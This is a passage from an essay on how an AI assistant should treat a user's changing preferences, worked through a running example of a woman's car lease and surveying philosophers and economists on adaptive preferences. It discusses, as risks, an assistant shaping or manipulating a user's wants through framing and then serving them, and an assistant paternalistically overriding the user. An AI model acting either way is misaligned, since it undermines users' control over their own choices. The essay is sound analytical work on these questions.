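Philosophers have reached a similar rule for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any options. A common test of a nudge is whether people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew considers the objection that they may do so only because the nudge changed their values. Trusting the final Nadia has the same problem. His stronger test, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, is whether people would endorse the nudge both before and after it.

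Requiring unanimity is extremely cautious, because one strongly opposed version of the person can block a plan, however much the others would gain. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can find no action that passes, its developers should consider whether to build it at all. The rule also makes the outcome depend heavily on what happens by default, which becomes important when the lease comes up for renewal.

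### The same objectives a year later

By then Nadia has the car and prefers driving. Suppose that the lease renews unless the assistant cancels it, and that another year of cycling would not change her taste back. The table gives the score for the car, then the score for cycling.

| Objective | When the employer offers the car | When the lease is due for renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 69 to 60: accept | 84 to 36: renew |
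| Final | 84 to 60: accept | 84 to 36: renew |
| Initial | 24 to 60: decline | 24 to 60 if the designer still uses her first preferences: cancel |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen version | Depends on the chosen version |
| Natural-shifts | 24 to 60 if she would have stayed a cyclist: decline | 84 to 36 if the past year counts as settled: renew |
| Constrained real-time | Car not allowed: decline | 84 to 36: renew |
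| Myopic | 2 to 5 in the first month: decline | 7 to 3 in the first month: renew |
| Unanimity | The cyclist objects: decline | The driver objects to cancelling: renew |

The objectives differ on whether the assistant should give Nadia the car, but once she has it, most of them imply that the assistant should let her keep it. Several that would have protected her preferences as a cyclist now protect her preferences as a driver, because they start from whatever she currently prefers. This would be true even if a car dealer had tricked her into the change. Only the initial objective, and the privileged one if the designer chooses her preferences as a cyclist, would still serve what she used to want, and they would disregard everything she has wanted since.

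### Giving each version a weight

Pettigrew offers a compromise in which every version counts to some degree. The theory grew out of a personal decision about whether to adopt a child, which might have changed the values by which to judge it. In such cases, Pettigrew argues, a person should think of themselves as "a corporate entity, a collective" whose members are their past, present and future selves. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of what those selves think of it:

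value = w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + … , where the weights add up to 1

Each U is one self's score for the outcome. If the outcome is uncertain, the person multiplies the value of each possibility by its probability and adds up the results.

Only the values need averaging. The person takes the probabilities from their present beliefs, which should already take account of anything their other selves know. Pettigrew compares this with deciding on behalf of a group. The others have no complaint if I rely on my own best estimate of the facts, since we all want to get the facts right, but they do have one if I rely on my own tastes.

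The book's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She scores police work at 3 and conservation at 5, but she knows that joining the police would make her value conformity more and raise her score for police work to 10. If she ignores her past and gives her present self a weight of w and her future self a weight of 1 − w, police work scores 3w + 10(1 − w). Conservation scores 5, because her values would not change in that job. She should join the police if w is less than 5/7.

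For Nadia's lease renewal, let w be the weight of the earlier self who cycled and 1 − w the weight of the self who now drives. Each month is then worth

driving: 2w + 7(1 − w)

cycling: 5w + 3(1 − w)

The assistant renews the car lease when w is below 4/7. This includes the case where the two selves have equal weight, because the driver prefers driving (7 against 3) more strongly than the cyclist prefers cycling (5 against 2).

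The threshold was lower when the employer first offered the car. Pettigrew averages only over the selves who would exist under each option, and if Nadia had turned the car down, the driver would never have existed. The average for cycling would then have been the full 5 a month, so the car would have scored higher only if w was below 2/5. This seems right, because an assistant has more reason to consider the preferences of a self who already exists than those of a self it would have to create.

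The rule leaves open how to set the weights, which can change the decision. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest in it and now wants to study physics. If friends invited her to join a band, it would be odd for her to accept because her old ambition had lasted longer. But if past preferences had no weight, they could never bind anyone to a promise or a plan, and Alice's request about unhealthy food would stop counting as soon as she changed her mind.

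Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward but raise two difficulties. First, if the weights change at each decision, the decisions may not form a consistent plan. If the assistant always gives the present Nadia a weight of 0.6 and the other Nadia 0.4, it will decline the car while she is a cyclist but renew the lease if she has become a driver, so whoever influences her first decides the outcome. Second, a person's scores may already include their view of their other selves. Bob's score of −100 for seeing conspiracy theories may reflect how little he cares about the satisfaction of the man he would become. Giving that man a separate weight would then override an opinion Bob has already expressed.

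The way a designer describes the options can also change the result. Pettigrew shows that the rule can rank two options one way when outcomes are described coarsely and the opposite way when they are described in more detail. The proposed remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves ever cares about. For Nadia, that would include the company of her colleagues and the safety of her route as well as "car" and "bicycle".

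### Whether two selves share a scale

This arithmetic assumes that a point means the same to the cyclist as to the driver, but the usual way of measuring how much someone wants things does not guarantee that. An economist gives the worst outcome a score of, say, 0 and the best 100, then offers the person gambles between them. If Nadia is indifferent between a month of driving and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the month of driving scores 70. The end points are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the economist could just as well have used 0 and 200. Pettigrew compares adding different selves' scores without a common scale to averaging the world's temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south.

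Suppose the assistant gives the earlier Nadia a weight of 0.6 at the renewal. Cycling then scores 4.2 and driving 4.0, so the assistant cancels the lease. Doubling the later Nadia's scores, to 6 for cycling and 14 for driving, changes neither her preferences nor the gambles she would accept. But cycling now scores 5.4 and driving 6.8, so the assistant renews. The threshold for w has risen from 4/7 to 8/11.

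The real-time objective has the same weakness. If the cyclist's scores at the original offer are doubled, the car gets 75 and cycling gets 120, which reverses the decision. The final objective's decision also reverses, because it compares the driver's 84 with the cyclist's 60, which doubling raises to 120. Unanimity and any objective that uses a single version throughout don't have this weakness, because they only compare scores from the same version.

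Pettigrew considers several ways to measure two selves' preferences on one scale. A person could imagine being each self in turn and compare, as the economist John Harsanyi suggested for comparing different people. But someone who has never had a child may be unable to imagine being a parent well enough, and the hardest decisions are often of this kind. Another method assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Strangely, this lets a man make a lemon ice cream more valuable to himself by imagining worse tortures, since each becomes the new 0 and moves the ice cream further up the scale.

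Finding something that both selves like equally can fix the size of a point on both selves' scales of value, but not where zero is. Aneri's feelings about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, for example, will presumably stay the same throughout a career in the police, so having chocolate instead of vanilla will make the same difference to her day as it did before. But the value of the whole day will have changed, because she will spend it as a police officer.

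For Nadia's renewal, the assistant needs to know only the size of a point. Both of her selves count whether she drives or cycles, so adding 2 to all the driver's monthly scores would raise both options by the same amount. For the original offer, where zero sits on the scale also matters, because the driver exists only if the assistant accepts. With equal weights, cycling wins 60 to 54, but if the driver's scores were 2 higher each month, the car would win 66 to 60.

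Pettigrew's preferred solution asks people to compare changes in value over time with differences they felt at one time. Suppose the earlier Nadia scored driving at 2, a month of cycling at 5, a rainy month of cycling at 3 and a perfect summer month of cycling at 7. She might now judge that cycling has lost as much of its appeal as rain used to take away, which was 2, so cycling has fallen from 5 to 3. She might also judge that driving has gained as much as the old difference between driving and a perfect month of cycling, which was 5, so driving has risen from 2 to 7. These two judgements are enough to put Nadia's present scores on her earlier scale.

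A person could at least try to answer this question, unlike most of the alternatives. But the answer relies on memory, and the person answering is always the later self. If Nadia has revised her past the way smokers in Ontario revised their memories of where they smoked, she will underestimate how much she used to love cycling. Even dated records can't contain the comparison, because the earlier Nadia had not yet experienced her later preferences.

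### Helping people without a theory

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be much use, and that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for a person whose preferences change. Better data would not solve the problem, because their analysis already assumes that the designer knows every version's scores and how each action would change the person. A better formula may not solve it either, because any rule that uses only the numbers must treat Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's exercise alike. Designers therefore face a trade-off between doing only what is unambiguously helpful, which may be very little, and risking mistakes by judging which influence is acceptable.

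They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another all the time without a theory of this kind. Parents, teachers and friends change the people they help, often on purpose, and others mostly find the results acceptable. A friend who knew Nadia well could give her sensible advice about the lease without knowing any of the eight objectives. Voting is another precedent, since countries hold elections even though theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences can meet every reasonable requirement.

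This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that assistants must wait for philosophers to agree, but it is less reassuring about how developers build assistants now. Nadia's friend never has to write down what counts as helping her, whereas a developer who trains a system on scores has chosen an objective, even if nobody discussed it. Ratings collected after each conversation tend to favour Nadia's final preferences, and a profile that nobody updates tends to favour her initial ones. Her friend is also only one of many influences and sees her for only part of the week, while the assistant may be involved in every journey she makes.

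People also consider how a preference changed, which none of these formulas includes. If a friend knew that Nadia had come to love driving on her own, the friend would probably tell her to keep the car. The friend might hesitate on learning that her employer had worn her down, even if her scores for cycling and driving were the same.

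## Judging which preference changes should count

A friend who learned that Nadia's employer had worn her down would probably take her new liking for driving less seriously, but might struggle to explain why. An outside cause can't be enough to disqualify a preference, because almost every preference has one. Nadia's liking for cycling probably had one too, perhaps a keen parent or a flat route to school. If her assistant ignored every preference with an outside cause, it would have almost none left to act on.

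Philosophers and economists have proposed several tests for deciding which preference changes deserve respect. The tests are based on what caused the change, whether the person approves of it, how much say they had in it, or what they choose when they understand their options.

### Sour grapes and character planning

The best-known test of a preference's origin comes from Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person has it because they believe the alternatives are out of reach, rather than because of any merit in what they can get. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) explains Elster's objection that such changes happen without the person's awareness and so undermine their autonomy.

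Read literally, the fable's fox is only wrong about how the grapes taste, and one bite would correct him. A fox who knows how they taste and no longer cares for them is a harder case.

Elster has no such objection to character planning, in which a person recognises that their options are limited and deliberately shapes their wants to fit. Nadia would have done this if she had read the city's announcement, expected to drive for years, and set out to enjoy it with a better car stereo and a list of audiobooks.

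The fox and the planner both end up wanting only what they can have, so Elster has to explain why only the fox's change is suspect. Colburn finds three explanations in Elster's work and rejects them all. Elster describes sour grapes as a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. He describes it as unconscious, but the desire to eat also arises without a conscious decision, and it doesn't threaten autonomy. He also says that drives shape the fox's preferences, while the planner follows a meta-preference, which is a preference about what to prefer. But a drive can produce a conscious plan, as when someone who is always hungry trains herself to like cheap food so that she can eat more.

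Colburn's own answer is that sour grapes involves covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox can hardly think "I dislike these grapes because I can't reach them" and go on disliking them. A planner knows the explanation from the start. The assistant could therefore test Nadia's preference by pointing out that she first praised driving in the week after the city cancelled the path. If she agrees and still likes driving as much as before, her preference did not depend on being unaware of its cause. If she likes driving less after thinking about it, her preference probably did depend on that. If she denies the connection, her response would be harder to interpret, since she might be right.

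Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead judges a preference change by whether the person's preferences still fit together afterwards. They do after character planning but not after sour grapes. If Nadia calls cycling to work unpleasant but still loves exercise, fresh air and weekend rides, she has changed her ranking of one journey but not the reasons for her old ranking. Colburn thinks this approach misses some important kinds of adaptation. The fox in the fable, for example, could presumably stop liking fruit altogether, and his preferences would then be coherent.

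Elster also notes that sour grapes usually lowers a person's opinion of what they can't have, whereas planning raises their opinion of what they can. In the invented scores used earlier, Nadia's score for driving rose from 2 to 7 while her score for cycling fell only from 5 to 3, which looks more like planning. Another sign is that sour grapes tends to change a person's tastes more than necessary. Nadia needed only to stop wanting to cycle to work after the path was cancelled, so if she now refuses a ride along a quiet canal on holiday, her taste has changed more than it had to. However, a planner could show these signs of sour grapes too.

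Elster's test applies most naturally to the cancelled path. Neither her colleagues' driving nor having a car took an option away from Nadia, so a liking that came from either is not adaptive in his sense. Colburn's test is broader because it looks for covert influence, which could include her colleagues' effect on her. René Girard thought that people hide their imitation from themselves, and if Nadia could enjoy driving only while she believed it was her own idea, her colleagues' influence would be covert. Habits usually pass Colburn's test, because people can know that they have got used to something and still like it.

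### Giving up what people have a right to

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Women and Human Development* that Elster condemns too many preference changes. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum wanted as a child to be the best opera singer in the world, and other people want to be basketball stars until they stop growing. Like the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, these people give up a desire they can't satisfy, and none of them chose the change through careful planning. Yet a good friend wouldn't urge a short adult to keep hoping for basketball stardom.

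Elster himself was concerned with cases such as feudalism, under which people did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum thinks such cases differ from the opera singer's because the people in them had given up things that human beings have a right to. To recognise the difference, an observer needs an account of what those things are, and knowing how the preference changed does not provide one.

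Nussbaum illustrates the problem with two Indian women. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage, and seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she knew this was how things were and would be.

In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also met women who had been severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to go back.

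The women's approval is encouraging, but it isn't enough to show that the change was good. People who have changed often approve of the change, as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed, and critics accuse programmes like this one of brainwashing. Nussbaum therefore argues separately that certain capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and safe from violence, are central to any decent human life. The women's later approval is only supporting evidence for that argument.

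Even people's reports about their own bodies can adapt to their circumstances. Nussbaum recounts the economist Amartya Sen's example of a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In it, 45.6 per cent of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows tended to be particularly badly off for food and health care. A health service that allocated doctors by patients' satisfaction would have sent them to the widowers. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that many writers reject happiness as a measure of wellbeing because people can adapt in this way.

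Nussbaum places this view between two extremes. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences alike, so it gives no grounds for criticising Jayamma's wages once she accepts them. Platonism ignores what people want and relies entirely on an independent argument about what is good, which shows too little respect for their experience. As a compromise, Nussbaum proposes that governments guarantee capabilities but leave people free not to use them, so a woman who has enough food may still fast.

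Nussbaum's argument concerns the basic principles of a constitution, so it does not show that an assistant may overrule one person's choice of transport. Still, under her test it matters what Nadia has stopped wanting. A cycle path is not a basic entitlement, so Nadia's loss of interest in one is closer to the opera singer's case than to Jayamma's. But if the streets had become dangerous at night and Nadia now said she preferred to stay in, that preference would be suspect under Nussbaum's test, whether it came from her colleagues, a long habit or a lack of hope.

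### In defence of adapting

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many of the adaptive preferences others dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Wanting something ordinarily gives a person some reason to pursue it, and Bruckner sees no general ground for denying this to wants that fit the person's circumstances. In his view, whether a person should act on a particular adaptive preference depends on their own appraisal of it. Some critics object that people who keep their ambitions very low to avoid disappointment may sincerely endorse those ambitions and still waste their lives.

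Dale Dorsey, another philosopher, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are bad, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are bad. A hypothetical case helps show why his argument is plausible. Two women accept beatings as a normal part of marriage, one because she sees no way out and the other because her mother taught her to. Only the first has an adaptive preference, but it would be strange to worry about her alone. The retired opera singer also has an adaptive preference, and it worries nobody. If Dorsey is right, evidence of adaptation would give an assistant a reason to look more closely at what a person has given up, but not a reason to discount what they now want.

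Serene Khader also moves the problem away from the person's mind. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's book of that name, Khader counts a preference as adaptive when three things are true:

- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing.
- The person might be persuaded to change it by thinking it over and by living in better conditions.

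This definition does not imply that the person is irrational or lacks autonomy. Khader sees deprived people as agents who make reasonable choices among bad options. The Philosopher similarly warns that if we define oppression as a loss of autonomy, we are likely to conclude that poor women are bad judges of what should happen to them.

Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and Nadia's assistant could make any of them. It might assume that she would still choose the car if every option were available, when she is only choosing the best of the options she has. It might overlook a trade-off that somebody has forced on her. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection by having unprotected sex because refusing would anger the husband she depends on for money and safety. That woman still cares about her health, and Nadia may still care about hers even if she drives to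 keep a job that requires her to arrive by eight. Finally, the assistant might mistake a good way of living for a deprived one because it is unfamiliar to the assistant's designers, as driving might be if they are cyclists.

Khader would have institutions start from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out with people what a better life would involve, rather than override them. People usually fail to want what is good for them only in some parts of their lives, so institutions can build on the sound preferences they already have. Jayamma, for example, accepted her wages but fiercely defended her bodily integrity. Khader admits that the approach is harder to defend when someone really doesn't want to flourish. The reviewer also objects that if a woman's preferences are sound and only her options are bad, it is unclear why anyone should call her preferences adaptive.

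### Whether the person endorses the change

Bruckner's appeal to people's own appraisal belongs to a long tradition. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin distinguished first-order preferences, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order preferences about them, such as wishing not to want one. Colburn reports that Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

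The assistant can therefore ask whether Nadia is glad to have become someone who likes driving. This question applies to changes caused by social influence, habit or expected outcomes. She might be pleased that her colleagues helped her get over a fear of motorways, ashamed that she has become too comfortable to face the rain, and relieved that she no longer minds about the path.

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objects that a person's higher-order preferences may be the ones that somebody else has shaped, and Colburn finds this objection powerful. For example, a woman who grew up believing that she should obey her husband may strongly want not to wash the dishes, but also strongly wish she did not have such disobedient wants. If higher-order preferences always take priority, her autonomy requires her to suppress her desire to rebel. Most people would say that this desire is a better sign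 of what she wants for herself than her wish to be rid of it.

Nadia could be in a milder version of the same position. If everyone at her office thinks serious professionals drive, she might approve of her liking for driving and be embarrassed by the envy she feels whenever a cyclist passes. An assistant that trusted her considered opinion would ignore the envy, even though it may be better evidence than that opinion.

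Asking Nadia to reflect harder doesn't help much either. In the experiments on choice blindness, people readily justified choices they had never made. An assistant that guides someone's reflection also influences it by choosing which memories to bring up and which questions to ask. Asking whether Nadia approves of her standards for approving of things only raises the same doubt about her answer.

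### What a better-informed person would want

Another approach is to consider what a person would want if they had the facts and made no errors of logic. It deals well with mistaken beliefs, such as an exaggerated fear of traffic.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to correct people's desires using only facts and logic, but Nussbaum argues that this approach can't go much further without the value judgements it is supposed to avoid. Brandt's list of errors includes desires and aversions that a culture has instilled and that direct experience would not have produced, such as a horror of collecting rubbish or of marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum replies that a child left to direct experience might also lack an aversion to cruelty and a passion for justice, in which case the method would remove those too.

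Brandt also held that an intense concern with other people's attitudes rests on the false belief that those attitudes are crucially important. If he was right, much of the preference change caused by social influence would not count. But whether Nadia should care what her colleagues think is not a question of fact, and someone who values fellowship more than Brandt did would answer it differently.

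The same difficulty arises with habits. Brandt discusses a man who grew up poor during the Depression, became wealthy and still bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt considers the man's desire to save exaggerated and expects it to shrink once he understands its source. Nussbaum asks how anyone could tell that it is exaggerated without a view about how much money a person should want.

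Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, idealises people more thoroughly by also imagining that they had "grown up farther together". An AI would act on these idealised people's wishes where they converged. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point for an AI acting for humankind, not a permanent rule, but the idea behind it applies to one person too. The proposal makes social influence part of the ideal, since people who grow up together influence one another.

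However, extrapolating Nadia's preferences requires the assistant to choose which experiences to imagine her having. She might want a bicycle after ten more years among cyclists, but a car after ten more among drivers. If these preferences do not converge, the method gives no answer. The assistant could instead predict how she would judge each option after trying it, but this fails for options that would corrupt her judgment, such as heroin. To exclude those options, the assistant would already need to know which changes are corrupting, which is what the method was supposed to determine.

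Some experiences also can't be judged in advance, however much information a person has. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what a thing is like in a way nothing else could and also changes what they care about. Paul's standard example is having a child, and another is becoming a vampire. All the vampires may recommend it, but becoming vampires changed the preferences they judge it by. Paul suggests that people who face such choices can decide whether they want to discover who they would become, since they can't compare how good the two lives would be for them.

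If Nadia asked the assistant whether she should have a child, it could tell her how satisfied other parents are, but not what she would want if she knew what parenthood was like, because the experience would already have changed her answer. Leasing a car is different for someone who has driven before, although Nadia couldn't learn from a week's trial how a year of habit would change her.

### How the change took place

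The researcher Nora Ammann asks whether people can determine for themselves how their values change. Someone who can't yet hear what is good about opera but goes to performances hoping to come to love it is aspiring to a new value. Ammann treats this as a model of legitimate change. Ammann considers it illegitimate to exploit how malleable a person's values are, even if the person ends up content.

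Under this test, the same kind of cause can produce legitimate or illegitimate changes. A colleague influences Nadia legitimately by lending her a car and letting her make up her own mind, but not by mocking her helmet until she gives in. A habit is acceptable if she can drop it, but less so if someone designed it to be hard to drop. Nobody has manipulated her if she gave up on the path because the city really cancelled it, but her employer has if it exaggerated how final the decision was to get her to accept the car.

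Ammann also argues that preventing legitimate change does harm. If a society arbitrarily stops people from pursuing new values, it restricts their freedom to shape their own lives. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, Ammann adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

An assistant could do this harm without forbidding anything. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, which starts from the observation that people notice what they care about. When they turn a value into a measure, such as a student's average grade, they look more closely at what the measure includes and stop noticing what it leaves out, so they lose the evidence that would have led them to correct the measure.

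Suppose the assistant sends Nadia a weekly report of her commuting time in minutes. This helps her compare routes at a glance. But after a few months she may choose by minutes alone and forget that she used to arrive in a better mood when she cycled. An assistant that suggests new hobbies based on what she already likes would narrow her life in a similar way.

A sceptic might say that a person's deepest values don't and shouldn't change, and that only the means of achieving them change. On this view, Nadia wanted comfort and company all along. This is close to Stigler and Becker's approach, and a little too flexible for the same reason.

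The greater difficulty is that self-determination comes in degrees. Most of what friends, teachers and advertisers do lies somewhere between informing people and manipulating them. A clever system could also control what Nadia gets to think about while her choices still look free. Ammann's account at least covers the behaviour of whoever influenced her, which a test of her present opinion would miss.

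### Relying on choices without true preferences

The economist Douglas Bernheim, who also worked on the theory of chosen preferences, would defer to people's choices unless they misunderstood what they were choosing. He separates direct judgements, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about ways of getting them. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas in it, but it contains pears. She likes apples better than pears, and there were apples in the red box. Her indirect judgement about which box to pick was mistaken, but an observer who overruled her direct judgement about fruit would only be expressing a different opinion about how to live.

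If Nadia drives because she wrongly thinks the road is dangerous, the assistant should discount her choice. If she understands her options and prefers driving, it should not matter whether her colleagues, the car or the cancelled path led her to that preference. Under this test, the assistant can still discount some motivated changes, such as when Nadia underestimates how much she would enjoy cycling again.

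Unlike many economists, Bernheim doubts that people have true preferences that their choices reveal more or less accurately. Like Paul Slovic, he thinks people construct preferences when they need them, and that the result can vary with the circumstances. So Nadia may have no true preference between cycling and driving for the assistant to uncover.

Bernheim leaves conflicts between well-informed choices unresolved, and counts one option as unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose that Nadia, fully informed both times, valued a car at $200 a month before she had one and values it at $400 now. If both answers deserve deference, the car is worth between $200 and $400 a month to her. The assistant should renew a lease that costs $150 and drop one that costs $450. At $300, her two valuations disagree, so the criterion doesn't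 determine whether to renew. This reflects the conflict accurately, but someone still has to decide about the lease, and one could argue that the $200 figure is out of date.

The economist Robert Sugden avoids judging preferences altogether. Under his opportunity criterion, it is better for people to have more opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if their wants are unstable or inconsistent. By this standard, the employer's offer was good for Nadia because it added an option, and cancelling the path was bad for her because it removed one, whether or not she still minds. A monthly lease would be better than a yearly one at the same price, since it would let her change her mind. The criterion works well for judging a city or a market but is less useful to an assistant that has to choose for her.

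Both approaches assume that the system does not itself produce the choices it defers to. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to create, intensify or narrow. If Nadia's assistant had shaped her wants in this way, even her well-informed choice of the car would not be independent evidence that the assistant had served her well.

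### Overriding an adaptation or serving it

An assistant that applies any of these tests risks paternalism, overruling someone for their own supposed good. Suppose it decides that Nadia's liking for driving is sour grapes and cancels the lease. She loses something she enjoys for the sake of something she no longer wants and may have no safe way to do. The assistant may also have misread her, and it has in effect told her it knows which of her wants are really hers.

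A system that screened preferences for signs of adaptation would second-guess poor users more often than rich ones, because poor users have had more to adapt to. It would therefore take some control away from the people who already have the least control over their lives.

But a system that always defers to people can become complicit in the mistreatment that shaped their preferences. Suppose Jayamma had an assistant that negotiated her wages and managed the family's money. It would learn that she accepts less than the men and doesn't object when her husband spends his earnings on himself. If it followed those preferences, it would settle for the lower wage and leave her to support the children, which would preserve the conditions that taught her to want so little.

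The harm can spread to others through the assistants' records. If hundreds of people like Nadia get used to driving and their assistants report that they are content, the city will have evidence that nobody needs a cycle path. Nussbaum makes the same objection to welfarism, which treats women who do not demand clean water as not needing it.

Developers are likely to hear about only one of these errors. Users will complain when an assistant overrides their preferences, but people who have adapted to deprivation seldom complain when it serves the preferences they formed that way. A company that relies on complaints to find its mistakes will therefore tend to correct its paternalism without noticing that it is also complicit in deprivation.

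The balance should depend on what the person has given up. When someone has settled into a preference without giving up anything basic, as Nadia has, overriding it is the worse error. Preferences like Jayamma's are a reason for the assistant to do more than comply, but even then Nussbaum's emphasis on capabilities supports giving her more options rather than choosing for her. The assistant could find out what the men earn and offer to ask for the same pay for her, and she could still say no.

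Serving a preference is also different from having created it. Once Nadia is happy driving, the car may be the better choice for her, even if someone was wrong to make her prefer it. Respecting her present preference does not excuse an employer or an assistant that manipulated her into it.

### How the tests apply to Nadia

The table assumes that Nadia's taste really has changed and considers each possible cause separately.

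| Test | Her colleagues changed it | Having the car changed it | Expecting no path changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: no unconscious adjustment to limited options | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count, unless she set out to like driving |
| Colburn: no covert influence | Counts if she can admit their influence and still like driving | Usually counts | Counts if her liking survives the explanation |
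| Nussbaum: no loss of a basic entitlement | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless she has given up on travelling safely |
| Khader: no conflict with basic flourishing | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Second-order endorsement | Counts if she is glad of it | Counts if she is glad of it | Counts if she is glad of it |
| Informed preference | Counts if it survives the facts about the road | Counts if it survives a fair trial of cycling | Counts if it survives hearing about other routes |
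| Ammann: a change she had a say in | Counts if they persuaded her, but not if they wore her down | Counts if she can still go back | Counts if nobody misled her about the path |
| Bernheim: no misunderstanding | Counts, but so may her earlier choices | Counts, but so may her earlier choices | Counts if she isn't misjudging how cycling would feel |
| Sugden: more opportunity | Doesn't judge the preference | Doesn't judge the preference | Doesn't judge the preference, but the lost path is a loss |

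Nadia's new preference would count under most of the tests, often on conditions the assistant could check by talking to her. The tests differ most on the cancelled path, where Elster would reject a change that Khader would accept. That difference matters less if Nadia knows of another safe route and still prefers to drive, because she is then no longer making do.

Her colleagues, the car and the path probably all affected her, and nobody can say how much of her liking came from each. This is a problem for Elster's test, which would accept part of her preference and reject the rest, because the assistant can't renew part of a lease. The assistant would do better to rely on tests of her present state, and to use what it knows about the causes to decide how carefully to check.

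## Deciding whether to follow, ask or wait

Under most of these tests, Nadia's liking for driving would count if a few checks turn out well. But the lease ends on a fixed date, and the assistant may have to act before it finishes checking. It can follow her new preference and renew, let the lease lapse, or pay to postpone the decision and find out more.

### When waiting is worth the cost

Suppose that renewing for a year would be worth 2 to Nadia if her taste for driving lasts, but would cost her 5 if it fades and leaves her paying for a car she doesn't want. Letting the lease lapse is worth 0. The leasing company also offers a one-month extension at a higher price, which costs her 0.5. During that month she can try cycling on a safe route, and the assistant can then renew only if she still wants the car. Assume for now that the month settles the matter. If p is the chance that her taste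 will last,

renewing now = 2p − 5(1 − p)

waiting = 2p − 0.5

| Chance that her taste lasts | Renewing now | Waiting a month | Letting the lease lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3.6 | −0.1 | **0** |
| 60% | −0.8 | **0.7** | 0 |
| 95% | **1.65** | 1.4 | 0 |

When p is 60 per cent, an assistant that followed the likelier preference would renew and lose 0.8 on average. Renewing at once is best only when 5(1 − p) is less than 0.5, that is, when p is above 90 per cent. When p is below 25 per cent, even the extension isn't worth its price.

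These thresholds depend heavily on how hard the decision is to undo. If Nadia could leave a new lease early for a small fee, her loss from a mistake would fall from 5 to 1. Renewing at 60 per cent would then be worth 0.8, while waiting would still be worth 0.7. The assistant might therefore help her more by negotiating a break clause than by studying her tastes for another month.

A month's trial may also give the wrong answer. If it were wrong one time in ten, whichever way her taste was going, waiting would be worth 0.38, which is still better than either alternative. The 60 per cent figure is a bigger worry, because an assistant that estimates 95 per cent when it should estimate 60 will renew when it ought to wait. The developer should check such estimates against what happened to other users.

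The calculation also assumes that the assistant should act on a preference if it lasts. Someone could manipulate Nadia into a preference that lasts for years, so the assistant still needs to apply the tests of legitimacy.

### Asking without moving the answer

Asking Nadia whether she will still want the car next year is easier than running a trial. Suppose her answer would be right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not her taste is going to last. Starting from 60 per cent, a yes would raise the assistant's confidence to 86 per cent and a no would lower it to 27 per cent. Waiting is best at both figures, so if the extension is available, the assistant would wait whatever she said and has no reason to ask. If there is no extension, asking helps, because renewing after a yes and letting the lease lapse after a no is worth 0.56 on average, compared with 0 for letting it lapse without asking.

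The wording of the question could spoil this. Suppose the assistant instead asks, "Shall I renew your lease as usual?" People whose taste will last still say yes 80 per cent of the time, but now 60 per cent of those whose taste will fade also say yes, because it is the easy answer. A yes then raises the assistant's confidence only to 67 per cent, and renewing after a yes loses 0.33 on average.

Kanwal and Tran go further and treat asking as an intervention that helps form the preference. They cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Their model separates the assistant's action from the "interaction structure", which includes how it presents information and frames the options. Designers control much of that structure. A developer who checked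 only which lease the assistant recommends could therefore miss the influence of a ticked box.

A neutral setting depends partly on timing. Hunger, stress and tiredness change what people choose, so the assistant shouldn't ask Nadia when she has just come in soaked from the rain or is late for work. It should give the full cost of both options, vary their order and preselect neither.

### Records, commitments and steering

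The assistant can interpret Nadia's answers much better if it has kept the old ones. Each record should include the date, the exact question, her options, who else could see her reply and whether the assistant had made a suggestion first. A single running score is not enough, because averaging hides any change. Nadia should be able to read, correct and delete these records, since a detailed history of how her wishes change would also help anyone trying to change them.

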